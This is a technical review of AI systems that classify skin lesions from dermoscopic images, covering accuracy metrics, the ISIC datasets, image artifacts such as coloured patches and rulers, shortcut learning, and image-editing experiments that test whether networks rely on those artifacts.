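# AI for skin cancer diagnosis from dermoscopic images: reliability, dataset artifacts and safety assurance

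## How dermoscopic AI works and how its accuracy is measured

Dermoscopic AI is software that estimates how likely a mole or other skin lesion is to be cancer from a magnified photograph. Researchers were training neural networks on such photographs by 1994, and since 2017 several systems have matched or beaten dermatologists in tests on stored images. Many learned from public collections, above all the ISIC Archive, where rulers, pen marks and other traces of how the photograph was taken sometimes correlate with the diagnosis. A system can then score well for reasons that have little to do with disease. Before relying on a system, a hospital needs to know which image features influence its output and how it performs on new patients. The hospital may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe for a stated use.

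### What a dermatoscope shows and what follows from it

Glare from the skin's surface hides what lies beneath. A dermatoscope is a magnifier with its own lamp that suppresses this glare, using either a film of liquid between lens and skin or polarising filters, to reveal colours and structures in the upper layers of the skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists the structures that clinicians look for: pigment network, globules, streaks, dots, blood vessels, and white or blue-grey areas. Some clinicians judge the overall pattern, while others score the features against a checklist.

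After the examination, the clinician can reassure and discharge the patient, photograph the lesion again some months later, or remove all or part of it and send the tissue to a pathologist. Clinicians monitor lesions because some melanomas at first look like a nevus, the ordinary benign mole. In a series of 206 melanomas that Pham and colleagues cite, 59.2% of those found during monitoring had none of the usual melanoma features and were detected only when clinicians compared the new image with the old one. A clinician or program that sees only one image cannot make this comparison.

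Missing a melanoma is a much more serious error than removing a harmless mole. Melanoma makes up fewer than 5% of skin cancers in the United States but causes about three quarters of the deaths, according to *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017). *From ABCD to AI* (Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues, 2026) puts five-year survival at close to 100% while the tumour remains localised and about 35% once it has spread to distant organs. A needless removal means a small operation and a scar for the patient, and it takes up clinic and laboratory time. Clinicians therefore accept several needless removals for each melanoma they catch. How many they should accept is a matter of judgement. Because benign lesions are so common, a slightly higher rate of false alarms can mean many extra operations.

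### From labelled photographs to a yes or no

Most dermoscopic systems of the past decade are convolutional neural networks. These networks apply layers of simple calculations to the pixel values, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The early layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter gives a strong signal wherever its pattern occurs, such as an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers combine these signals into larger patterns. *What is AI?* (Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues, 2020) points out that the filters could in principle come to match the structures dermatologists name, although in practice they probably differ.

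The filters' weights are set by training, not by hand. Esteva and colleagues followed the usual sequence. They began with Inception v3, a Google network already trained to sort 1.28 million everyday photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, because what it had learned about natural images carries over to skin. They removed the last layer, which named the objects, and retrained the network to name skin diseases. They had 129,450 labelled images, including 3,374 dermoscopic ones, and set aside 1,942 biopsy-proven images for testing.

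For each training image, the network produces a probability for every disease, and software compares these probabilities with the label. Backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts that weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the training images, the outputs largely match the labels. The team also rotated, cropped and flipped the images at random so that a lesion's orientation would not matter.

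The network received only pixels and disease labels. No one marked where the lesion was in each image, so any visual feature that helped predict the label could influence the network's weights.

The trained network gives probabilities for 757 fine-grained disease classes, and adding up those for every kind of melanoma yields a single score, P, between 0 and 1. To turn the score into a test, someone has to choose a threshold t and treat a lesion as suspicious when P ≥ t. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but also flags more benign moles. Training does not determine the threshold, which depends on how one weighs missed melanomas against false alarms. The score may also be poorly calibrated, meaning that it does not match the actual frequency of melanoma. For example, far fewer than 80% of lesions that score 0.8 may turn out to be melanoma.

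### Counting the errors

Counting a system's errors requires knowing the correct diagnoses. The method used to establish them is called the reference standard. For skin cancer, it is usually histopathology, the examination of removed tissue under a microscope. Doctors do not remove every mole that looks harmless, so image collections use weaker standards for many benign lesions. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset*, describe a widely used set of 10,015 dermoscopic images in which pathology confirmed 53.3% of the diagnoses. For the others, they accepted a nevus as benign if it had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half, or they relied on two experts who independently gave the same benign diagnosis. For some facial lesions, they used confocal microscopy, which shows living skin in nearly cellular detail.

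The method used to confirm a diagnosis varies with the diagnosis itself, and even with the camera. Of the 3,954 images from the Vienna clinic's mole-monitoring system, 3,720 show nevi, and pathology confirmed the diagnosis in only 1.2% of those.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cancers that it does not flag. Pham and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy reached 85.7% sensitivity and 81.3% specificity for melanoma, while primary care physicians reached 49.5% and 91.3%. The primary care physicians missed about half the melanomas but raised fewer false alarms, so the two groups may differ in how readily they call a lesion melanoma as well as in skill.

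A program with an adjustable threshold has a pair of sensitivity and specificity values for each setting. Plotted together, these pairs form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-cancer, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC measures only how well the scores rank lesions, two systems with the same AUC can miss very different numbers of melanomas, depending on the thresholds their users set.

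A patient whose lesion the software has flagged wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be cancer. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged lesions that are cancer. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared lesions that are not. Both depend on prevalence, the proportion of cancers among the lesions tested:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

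PROVE-AI, a prospective study that Pham and colleagues review, tested an open-source algorithm on 603 lesions, of which 95 (about 16%) were melanomas. At a threshold meant to catch 95% of melanomas, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 37.4%. The table applies that sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 lesions, at the study's melanoma rate and at an assumed rate of 2%.

| Result in 1,000 lesions | 160 melanomas (16%) | 20 melanomas (2%) |
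|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 155 | 19 |
| Melanomas missed | 5 | 1 |
| Other lesions flagged | 526 | 613 |
| Other lesions cleared | 314 | 367 |
| Positive predictive value | 23% | 3% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | over 99% |

If surgeons removed every lesion the software flagged, they would take out between four and five lesions for each melanoma in the first group and about 33 in the second, even though the software is the same. The negative predictive value in the second group is less impressive than it looks, since a rule that called every lesion harmless would be right 98% of the time. The calculation holds sensitivity and specificity constant, but in practice they change too, because the benign lesions in a general clinic differ from those that doctors refer to a specialist centre.

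### The ISIC Archive and its challenges

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) is a partnership of academic and industrial groups that promotes standards for skin images and runs the ISIC Archive, which holds 549,571 public images. In 2016 it began running competitions, called challenges, in which the organisers release labelled training images and rank entrants' predictions on a separate test set.

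Entrants in the first ISIC challenge had 900 training images and had to distinguish melanoma from benign lesions. In 2018 they had the 10,015 images of HAM10000 and had to choose among seven diagnoses. The 2019 test included a category for diseases absent from the training images, and the 2020 challenge grouped 33,126 images by patient and drew 3,308 teams. The next challenge, in 2024, used small crops from whole-body photographs instead of dermoscopic images. In August 2025, ISIC opened a benchmark that pairs each dermoscopic image with an ordinary close-up. The benchmark is part of a dataset that *MILK10k* (2025) describes as covering 48 diagnoses.

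Shared images let researchers compare their systems on equal terms. They also spread any peculiarity of the Archive through much of the field.

### How the claim of dermatologist-level accuracy arose

In reader studies, doctors and a program judge the same images. Esteva and colleagues asked at least 21 dermatologists whether they would biopsy or treat each lesion or reassure the patient. The network's AUC exceeded 0.91 in each of three tests, one of them dermoscopic, and most of the dermatologists fell below its ROC curve.

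A year later, *Man against machine* (Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, 2018) compared a network with 58 dermatologists on 100 dermoscopic images. The dermatologists averaged 86.6% sensitivity and 71.3% specificity; at the same sensitivity, the network reached 82.5% specificity. *Deep learning outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2019) found a wider gap with a network trained on 12,378 openly available images. At 74.1% sensitivity, the network's specificity was 86.5% and the dermatologists' was 60%. Philipp Tschandl led the largest of these studies, which compared 511 readers with the 139 algorithms from ISIC's 2018 challenge. On batches of 30 images, the algorithms averaged about two more correct diagnoses than the readers. Du‐Harpur and colleagues report that the three best algorithms also outperformed experts with more than ten years' experience.

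Medical Xpress (2018) claimed more than Haenssle's study had measured when it announced that "AI is better than dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer". The study used a selected set of 100 images, and the doctors saw no patients in person. In the first round they saw only one dermoscopic image per case. A second round added clinical information and further images, which raised the doctors' specificity to 75.7%, still below the network's. Medical Xpress (2019) noted that the readers in Tschandl's study were not told the patient's age or how long the lesion had been there, and the algorithms were significantly less accurate on lesions from centres that had supplied no training images.

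The mix of cases was also artificial. In Esteva's dermoscopic comparison, 71 of the 111 lesions were malignant. At that prevalence, the test in the table above would have a positive predictive value of about 73%.

Some evidence suggests that these conditions held the doctors back. Du‐Harpur and colleagues note that the experts in Tschandl's study had a sensitivity of 81.2%, whereas a Cochrane review found 92% for dermatologists using dermoscopy. They also object to treating a decision to biopsy as a diagnosis of malignancy, because the decision reflects risk. That objection explains little of Esteva's result, because the team also asked dermatologists directly whether lesions were malignant and got similar answers. The lack of a patient and of an ordinary mix of lesions is a stronger objection. Marchetti and colleagues (2018), who compared dermatologists with entries to the first ISIC challenge,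 wrote that their results could not be extrapolated to clinical practice. The reader studies did establish that networks can classify selected photographs at least as well as most doctors working from much the same material.

### Foundation models and multimodal language models

Esteva's network needed a diagnosis for every skin image it learned from, whereas a foundation model does most of its learning from images without diagnoses. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PanDerm, a foundation model trained on more than 2 million skin images from 11 institutions. During training, part of each image is hidden and the network learns to predict a numerical summary of the missing part. The model is then adapted to a particular task using a smaller labelled set, often with 5 to 10% of the labels usually required. In a reader study,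 PanDerm improved clinicians' diagnostic accuracy on dermoscopic images by 11%.

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. The model in *Derm1M* (2025) classifies a lesion by comparing its image with sentences such as "This is a dermatological image of melanoma" and choosing the best match. A user can therefore add a disease by writing another sentence.

Users can also ask multimodal large language models, the general-purpose chatbots that accept images, for a diagnosis. Their results vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology* reports that, on 807 images of melanomas and nevi, ChatGPT-4o reached 96.5% sensitivity with dermoscopy but had lower specificity, while Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite pattern. Andrei and colleagues tested three later models on 100 close-up photographs from the ISIC Archive, none of them dermoscopic. Gemini 3 correctly classified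 94% of the benign lesions but missed 26 of the 50 cancers. Its AUC of about 0.80 shows that its confidence ratings ranked the lesions fairly well, but its cut-off for "malignant" was far too high for screening. Newer models that the team tried, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to give a diagnosis, so these figures describe older systems.

### Artifacts, spurious correlations and shortcuts

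An artifact is anything in an image other than the patient's skin or lesion, or anything that comes from how the picture was taken. Examples include rulers, coloured patches and dark corners, and researchers usually count hair as well. ISIC provides labels for hair, gel or fluid, and pen ink in its newer images.

Suppose nurses at one hospital draw a purple ring around lesions due for surgery before photographing them. Ink appears in 60% of melanoma pictures and 10% of nevus pictures. This is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between an image feature and the diagnosis that comes from how the data were collected and may not hold elsewhere. A network trained on these pictures can reduce its error by raising the melanoma score whenever purple ink is present. If it does this instead of using features of the disease, it has learned a shortcut.

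Such a network could reach an AUC of 0.75 at this hospital using the ink alone, because the rule "purple means melanoma" has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% there (counting ties as half). A test on more pictures from the same hospital would confirm that figure. In a clinic that draws no rings, the rule's AUC would fall to 0.5, and in one that rings every lesion, the rule would classify every nevus as a melanoma. A real network would probably combine the ink with genuine signs of disease, which makes the shortcut harder to notice because the network would keep part of its accuracy at other clinics.

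Large general models can have the same fault. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that purple dots in an image affected the probability of "malignant" given by OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text. The effect appeared for patients with dark skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but for patients with light skin only when it had none.

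## What inspection of the public datasets has found

A model can learn a shortcut from an artifact only if the artifact is more common with one diagnosis than with another. Anyone can look for such artifacts before training a model by counting how often each one appears with each diagnosis. Audits of the ISIC collections have found several, along with duplicate images, uncertain labels and hospitals that supplied mostly one kind of lesion.

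### Coloured patches

The artifact most unevenly split between benign and malignant images is an oval, brightly coloured patch on the skin beside the mole. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) calls it a band-aid, while *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) calls it a colour calibration chart. In a selection of 21,804 images from the ISIC Archive, the 2021 paper reports patches in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

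The patches probably come from SONIC, the Study of Nevi in Children, which Scope discusses in *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children*. *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets* (Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues, 2022) lists 9,251 SONIC images in the Archive, slightly more than the number of patched images. Tschandl and colleagues counted 13,786 dermoscopic images in the Archive in February 2018, exactly the sum of SONIC and seven smaller sets on Cassidy's list. Two thirds of the Archive, which was then the standard source for this research, therefore seems to have come from one study of children's moles.

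Melanoma is very rare in children, so a study of children's moles yields thousands of benign images and almost no cancers. If its photographers routinely placed a patch beside the mole, the patch became a sign of a benign lesion only because the patients were children. The evidence that the patches came from such a study is circumstantial, but the numbers fit closely.

Consider a rule that ignores the lesion, calls an image benign if it contains a patch and calls it suspicious otherwise. On Nauta's selection it would score:

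Sensitivity = 2,506 / 2,506 = 100%

Specificity = 8,973 / 19,298 ≈ 46.5%

AUC ≈ 0.465 × 1 + 0.535 × 0.5 ≈ 0.73

The last line follows from the definition of the AUC. A randomly chosen benign image has a patch 46.5% of the time, in which case the cancer image gets the higher score. Otherwise the two images tie, which counts as half. For comparison, the algorithm in the PROVE-AI study cleared 37.4% of benign lesions in patients and missed a few melanomas. The patch rule would flag every lesion in a clinic that uses no patches, and it would miss any melanoma that had a patch beside it.

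How much the patches matter depends on which Archive images a research team used. HAM10000 and a large Barcelona collection make up all but 2,903 of the 25,331 training images in the ISIC 2019 challenge, so most of the SONIC images, and presumably most of the patches, are not in that set.

### Rulers and surgical ink

Doctors have medical reasons for including rulers and ink in images. A ruler records size, and a diameter above 6 mm is one of the usual warning signs of melanoma, so doctors have more reason to measure a lesion that looks worrying. Ink shows a surgeon where to cut or helps a colleague find the right mole. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* notes that such markings may correlate with lesion severity. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, consider it unrealistic to expect every dermatologist to give up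 these aids, and think some might be less accurate without them.

The most detailed count covers the 25,331 ISIC 2019 training images. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) examined every image and made masks, black-and-white maps of the pixels an artifact covers. They traced ink by hand in image-editing software, and three reviewers checked the results. For rulers and hair, they used a neural network called ChimeraNet and corrected its output where necessary. They found rulers in 3,445 images (13.6%) and ink in 621 (2.5%).

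The team did not break these totals down by diagnosis, but each mask carries the filename of its image, so other researchers can match the masks to the published diagnoses. Ink has limited use as a shortcut, because even if every inked image showed a melanoma, only 13.7% of the set's 4,522 melanomas would be inked. Rieger and colleagues made a rough count of rulers by diagnosis. In their selection from the Archive, about 13% of cancerous images and 5% of benign ones contained a ruler.

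Cues this rare add little to an overall score. They could still change the diagnosis for patients whose images contain them, but any resulting errors would barely lower a score averaged over thousands of mostly unmarked images.

Ordinary hospital collections contain these artifacts too. *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues, 2025) examined 25,849 images that the University Hospital of Modena took between 2003 and 2019. Rulers appeared in 7% of the images, ink in 1.9% and coloured patches in none. The paper describes such artifacts as almost completely absent from the Modena images, yet ink is nearly as common there as in ISIC 2019.

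### Dark corners, hair and gel

Dark corners appear when the round field of the dermatoscope does not fill the rectangular photograph. Wegley and colleagues found them, or similar shadows at the edges, in 9,187 images (36.3%), more than twice the number that contained rulers or ink. The instrument, the lighting and any later cropping determine whether the corners are dark, so dark corners can help identify where a picture came from. They become a clue to the diagnosis if different hospitals contribute different kinds of lesions.

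Hair is harder to classify as a nuisance because it varies with age, sex and part of the body, all of which also affect the risk of cancer. Part of any link between hair and diagnosis may therefore hold in other clinics. Tschandl and colleagues kept images with coarse hairs in HAM10000 because doctors see them in practice. Wegley and colleagues produced hair masks but did not count the images with hair. Any count would depend on ChimeraNet, whose masks are imperfect. On HAM10000 it scored 0.65 on the Jaccard index, which divides the area shared by the predicted and correct masks by the total area that either covers.

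Whether an image shows gel bubbles or the edge of a smear of gel depends partly on the instrument and local practice, because polarised dermatoscopes can work without liquid. The HAM10000 team removed images in which bubbles obscured the lesion.

### How closely seven artifacts follow the diagnosis

In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) checked each image by hand for all of these artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. They examined 2,594 images from the ISIC 2018 challenge and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many difficult cases. They then calculated the correlation between each artifact and malignancy, on a scale from −1 to 1.

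The correlations were modest. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a network might combine many weak clues into a strong one. They think the important clues are more likely to be ones people cannot see, such as small differences in equipment or procedure. If so, counting visible objects will miss them.

A modest correlation can also understate how well an artifact predicts the diagnosis. In the selection of images that Nauta and colleagues used, no cancer had a patch, and the presence or absence of a patch alone gives an AUC of 0.73. The correlation between patches and malignancy is still only about −0.30, because cancers are a small minority and more than half of the benign images have no patch either.

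Networks can detect the artifacts. Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise each one, and on ISIC images the networks' AUCs ranged from 0.85 for gel bubbles to 0.98 for rulers and patches. When the team blacked out 90% of each image, the patch detector still reached 0.98 and the others 0.71 to 0.88. On complete images from the Atlas, which contained no patches or gel borders, the ISIC-trained detectors for the other five artifacts reached 0.70 to 0.87.

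### The hospital and the camera as clues

HAM10000 combines images from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. The Queensland practice, which sees many patients with severe sun damage, supplied 295 of the 327 images of actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, which are precursors or very early forms of squamous cell cancer. The Vienna clinic's mole-monitoring system, MoleMax, supplied 3,720 of the 6,705 nevi but only 24 of the 1,113 melanomas. Melanomas make up 0.6% of the MoleMax images and 20% of the Vienna clinic's other digital images.

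A program that recognised MoleMax images could therefore rule out melanoma in all of them and be right more than 99% of the time. Tschandl and colleagues cropped these images to a standard size, which removed one obvious clue to their source. Other clues may remain, since networks easily distinguished camera models in research cited by Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei.

The ISIC 2019 challenge added images from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. *BCN20000* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2019) describes the full collection as 19,424 images from 2010 to 2016, including lesions on nails and mucous membranes, lesions too large for the lens and lesions with little pigment. HAM10000 had excluded nails and mucous membranes, so in the combined set the body site can indicate which hospital an image came from.

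Cassidy and colleagues list the sources of the 33,126 training images in the 2020 challenge: Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York supplied 11,108, Brisbane 8,449, Barcelona 7,311, Vienna 4,374 and Sydney 1,884. Only 584 (1.8%) show melanoma, compared with about 18% in 2019. Researchers often combine the two years to get more training images, and any visible difference between the releases then becomes a clue to the diagnosis.

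The table shows how well a rule would do using only one clue. The camera and release rows assume that a program could identify the source perfectly.

| Rule | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coloured patch means cancer | Archive selection | 100% | 46.5% | 0.73 |
| Any source but MoleMax means melanoma | HAM10000 | 97.8% | 44.1% | 0.71 |
| 2019 release means melanoma | ISIC 2019 and 2020 combined | 88.6% | 61.0% | 0.75 |
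| Ruler means cancer | Archive selection, rough count | 13% | 95% | 0.54 |
| Ink means melanoma | ISIC 2019, if all inked lesions were melanomas | 13.7% | 100% | 0.57 |

The camera and the year of release are about as informative as the patch. Someone looking through the images would notice the patch but could easily miss the other two.

### Repeated images and leaking test sets

A test score means little if the test images were also in the training set. Cassidy and colleagues searched the ISIC challenge sets of 2016 to 2020 for identical files and for reduced-size copies that kept the original's ISIC code. They removed 14,310 of 71,372 training images, including all 10,015 in the 2018 training set, which ISIC had reused in 2019.

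Training and test images hardly overlap within any one year. The team found three identical files in 2016, two in 2017 and none after that. Mixing years is much riskier, because the 2019 training set contains smaller copies of 594 of the 600 test images from 2017. A network trained on the 2019 set and tested on the 2017 set would be tested almost entirely on images whose diagnoses were included in its training data. A search for identical files would miss these copies, because resizing changes the file. Of 35 prominent papers the team surveyed, 22 used more than one ISIC set, and only five mentioned removing duplicates.

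Different photographs of the same mole or patient cause a similar problem, because a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set. Cassidy and colleagues kept different photographs of the same mole, since a new angle or magnification can be useful for training. In ISIC 2019, the 23,247 images with a lesion code show only 11,848 lesions. The 2020 training images come from either 2,056 or 3,078 patients (Cassidy's team gives both figures), or more than ten images per patient on average in either case.

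Repeated images of the same patients are now a much bigger problem than exact copies. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) cleaned a set of 70,843 images from the Archive. Removing identical files left 69,982 images, and then removing further images of the same patients left 35,884. This second step removed 53% of the benign images and 17% of the malignant ones. Patients with many photographs therefore contribute mainly benign lesions, and a network that recognised a familiar patient's skin could often guess the label.

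### Labels without histopathology

Pathology confirmed the diagnosis for just over half of the images in HAM10000. Tschandl and colleagues reported that it had done so for only 26.3% of the 13,786 images in the older ISIC Archive in early 2018. ISIC 2020 gives no specific diagnosis for 27,124 of its 33,126 training images and labels those lesions benign.

Some of these lesions may be undetected cancers, in which case a network that correctly flags one is scored as wrong. Cassidy and colleagues describe an experiment by Hekler and colleagues, who trained a network on dermatologists' majority opinions. Its accuracy was 75.0% when measured against such opinions and 64.2% against biopsy results. The network had learned some of the doctors' errors. The experiment used only 804 images, all of lesions that doctors had thought worth a biopsy, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary moles.

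Case selection can make a benchmark too easy. HAM10000 includes diagnoses based on expert opinion only if they were unequivocal. It also excludes lesions whose pathology report was ambiguous, such as a probable nevus that might be turning into melanoma. These were reasonable ways to get clean labels, but they removed many of the borderline lesions on which doctors most want help. Specificity measured on the remaining images is likely to be higher than the same program would achieve in a clinic.

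### What MILK10k changed

MILK10k, released in 2025, fixes several of these faults. It covers 5,240 lesions from five centres in Austria, Turkey, Australia, the United States and North Macedonia, and pathology confirmed 95.7% of the diagnoses. It includes non-pigmented lesions, which HAM10000 left out. For lesions that already had a dermoscopic image in the Archive, ISIC gives that image's code so researchers can remove the overlap. The metadata record skin tone on a six-step scale, although most patients fall in the middle.

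Each image also has computer-generated scores for hair, gel and pen ink, which let users compare a program's accuracy on images with and without these artifacts. Rulers, coloured patches and dark corners have no such scores. The metadata fields also do not include the hospital, so users cannot easily check whether one centre supplied most of the cases of a disease.

Relying on pathology for better labels changed the mix of lesions, leaving few harmless-looking moles. *JI-ADF* (2026), which describes a diagnostic program trained on MILK10k, lists 2,017 basal cell carcinomas, 597 nevi and 360 melanomas among 4,192 training lesions. About two thirds of these lesions are cancers, whereas two thirds of HAM10000 are nevi. Good results on MILK10k show that a program can sort suspicious lesions, but it has been trained on few of the ordinary moles that are common in screening clinics.

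The accompanying test set has 479 lesions, which *MILK10k* states come from the same five centres as the rest of the dataset. If a centre tends to photograph some diagnoses differently from others, the same pattern will probably appear in the test images. A program that relies on that pattern as a shortcut would then score higher, and the test would not expose the problem.

### An available shortcut may go unused

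Counting artifacts can show that a shortcut is available, but not that a network uses it. Rieger and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the Archive images. Its AUC was 0.93 on the full test set and 0.87 on the test images without patches. This drop is not good evidence that the network relied on patches, because a second network, trained without patched images, scored 0.93 and 0.88. The second network could not have learned that patches go with benign lesions. The patched images are therefore probably easier to classify for some other reason, perhaps because children's moles look so unlike adult cancers.

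Bolelli and colleagues go further, arguing from their own tests of trained networks that the evidence does not support claims of strong bias in the ISIC data. Counting patches or rulers cannot settle that dispute. A more direct test is to add or remove the artifact while leaving the lesion unchanged, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

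## Experiments that change the image and watch the diagnosis

Suppose a photograph shows a mole with a ruler beside it. A researcher records the cancer score a trained network gives the image, edits the ruler out without changing the mole, and runs the network again. The network normally gives identical images identical scores, so any difference between the two scores comes from the edit.

Comparing separate groups of images gives no such assurance. Rieger and colleagues' network did worse on images without patches, but those images also showed different lesions. Editing keeps the lesion the same, and for a single image the effect of an artifact is simply

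Effect = P(malignant) with the artifact − P(malignant) without it

A positive value means that the artifact pushes the network towards a diagnosis of cancer. Whether the diagnosis changes also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the result from benign to suspicious, while a larger rise from 0.05 to 0.30 leaves it benign.

Adding or removing an artifact can have side effects. A pasted ruler may hide some skin, and software that paints over a ruler may leave an odd texture. Careful experimenters therefore also make a control edit with the same side effects but without changing the artifact. Even then, a changed score does not prove that the network learned a shortcut, because networks can also behave erratically when an image contains something absent from their training images.

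### Erasing the lesion

The most drastic edit removes the lesion itself. If a network can still tell melanomas from benign lesions, something else in the images carries information about the diagnosis. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) did this in three steps in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They used the melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses (common benign growths) in the ISIC images that they later checked for artifacts. They first blacked out every pixel inside the lesion's outline, which removed its colours and structures but left its silhouette. Next they hid the silhouette behind a black rectangle. Finally they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299 × 299 image, to conceal the lesion's size.

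At each step the team trained a new network on the edited images and tested it on other images edited in the same way. They did this with ten random splits of the ISIC images. They also trained on the whole ISIC set and tested on images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. In their 2020 paper, Bissoto and colleagues list the AUCs from these tests beside those from a further edit, which gives every picture the same background by replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images.

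| What the network could see | ISIC | ISIC, averaged background | Atlas | Atlas, averaged background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Silhouette of the lesion | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Rectangle over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

With the lesion and most of the surrounding skin hidden, the networks still reached an AUC of about 0.71 on both collections. Entirely black images gave 0.5, the value expected by chance. The 2019 paper attributes the result to artifacts and other traces of how the images were taken, and notes that 0.71 is higher than the 0.67 achieved by the 157 dermatologists in Brinker's study.

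That comparison exaggerates the finding. The dermatologists judged different images and gave a yes or no for each lesion instead of a score. The AUC of a yes-or-no decision is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Brinker's dermatologists had a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 60%, which average 67%. The network's AUC uses its whole range of scores, which gives the network an advantage.

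In the bottom row of the columns with an averaged background, almost nothing but the black rectangle differs between images, yet the AUC is still 0.598 on ISIC and 0.641 on the Atlas. The team centred the rectangle on the lesion and enlarged it for lesions that didn't fit, so its position and size still carried some information about the lesion. Melanomas tend to be larger than benign moles, so some of the surprising performance may come from a genuine sign of disease. The rest of the 0.711 AUC on ISIC has to come from the rim of visible skin and anything on it.

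The rim may contain medically useful information. Bissoto and colleagues thought in 2019 that this was unlikely, because the checklists doctors use do not refer to the rim. But the skin around a lesion can show sun damage and hint at the patient's age and the lesion's location on the body, all of which are relevant to cancer risk. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the surroundings may provide legitimate context. The rim helped on both the Atlas and ISIC, which fits this explanation but also fits the team's suspicion that the two collections share some artifacts.

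The top row is more reassuring than the rest of the table. A network trained on images of the lesion against an averaged background reached 0.815 on ISIC, only about 0.05 less than one trained on complete images, so the lesion contains most of the information needed for the diagnosis. Because the team trained a new network for each edit, the lower rows measure what information the edited images contain, not how much an ordinary network relies on the rim when the lesion is also visible.

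In the 2019 paper, the team also tried the reverse, giving the network extra medical information in the form of maps showing where pigment network, globules and three other structures appeared in each lesion. The AUC did not improve, and a network given only the maps did worse than one given only the skin around the lesion. The team took this as a sign that the dataset obscures useful relationships between structures and diagnosis. A simpler explanation is that the maps were too crude, since they recorded where a structure was but not whether it looked regular, which matters to a dermatologist.

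### Removing and inserting coloured patches

Nauta and colleagues edited the test images without changing the trained network, so their results concern a network as a clinic might receive it. They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on 80% of the Archive selection in which only benign images had patches, and tested it on the other 20%. They treated a lesion as malignant if its score reached 0.4, a threshold they chose to catch more cancers.

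To remove a patch, they used inpainting, in which a second network fills a hole in a picture with plausible pixels. The network had first learned to complete photographs of celebrities' faces, and the team retrained it on images without patches so that it would paint only skin. They located the patches with masks from Rieger's team. Some masks left a coloured edge uncovered, from which the network might have rebuilt the patch, so they widened every mask before inpainting.

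They summarised the effect of the edits as the mean absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = (1/n) × Σ |P(x′) − P(x)|

x is an original image, x′ is its edited version, and P is the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis. The sum runs over all n images. A MAD of 0 means the edit did not change the probability for any image, and a MAD of 0.25 means it changed the probability by 25 percentage points on average. Since the MAD ignores the direction of the change, the team also counted how many images moved towards the wrong diagnosis and how many crossed the threshold.

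| Result | Patch removed from benign images | Patch inserted into malignant images |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.268 | 0.462 |
| Moved towards the wrong diagnosis | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Crossed the threshold | 21.1% | 69.5% |
| Correct before the edit | 99.9% (specificity) | 88.6% (sensitivity) |
| Correct after the edit | 78.8% (specificity) | 19.1% (sensitivity) |

Inserting patches impaired the network's performance far more. The team tested 361 malignant images, after discarding those in which the patch overlapped the lesion. The network recognised about 320 of these cancers in the original images and about 69 with a patch beside the lesion. A clinic could cause the same error by placing a patch next to a lesion before it was diagnosed.

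Two control edits support these results. In the first, the team inpainted a random oval in images that had never contained a patch. Scores changed little on average: sensitivity went from 0.902 to 0.870 and specificity from 0.537 to 0.559. Most of the large changes occurred where the oval covered part of the lesion. A few occurred where it covered ruler markings, which suggests that the network was also using rulers. When inpainting shifted the score, it tended to make a lesion look slightly more benign. Removing patches made lesions look more malignant, so this side effect would tend to reduce the measured effect of removing them.

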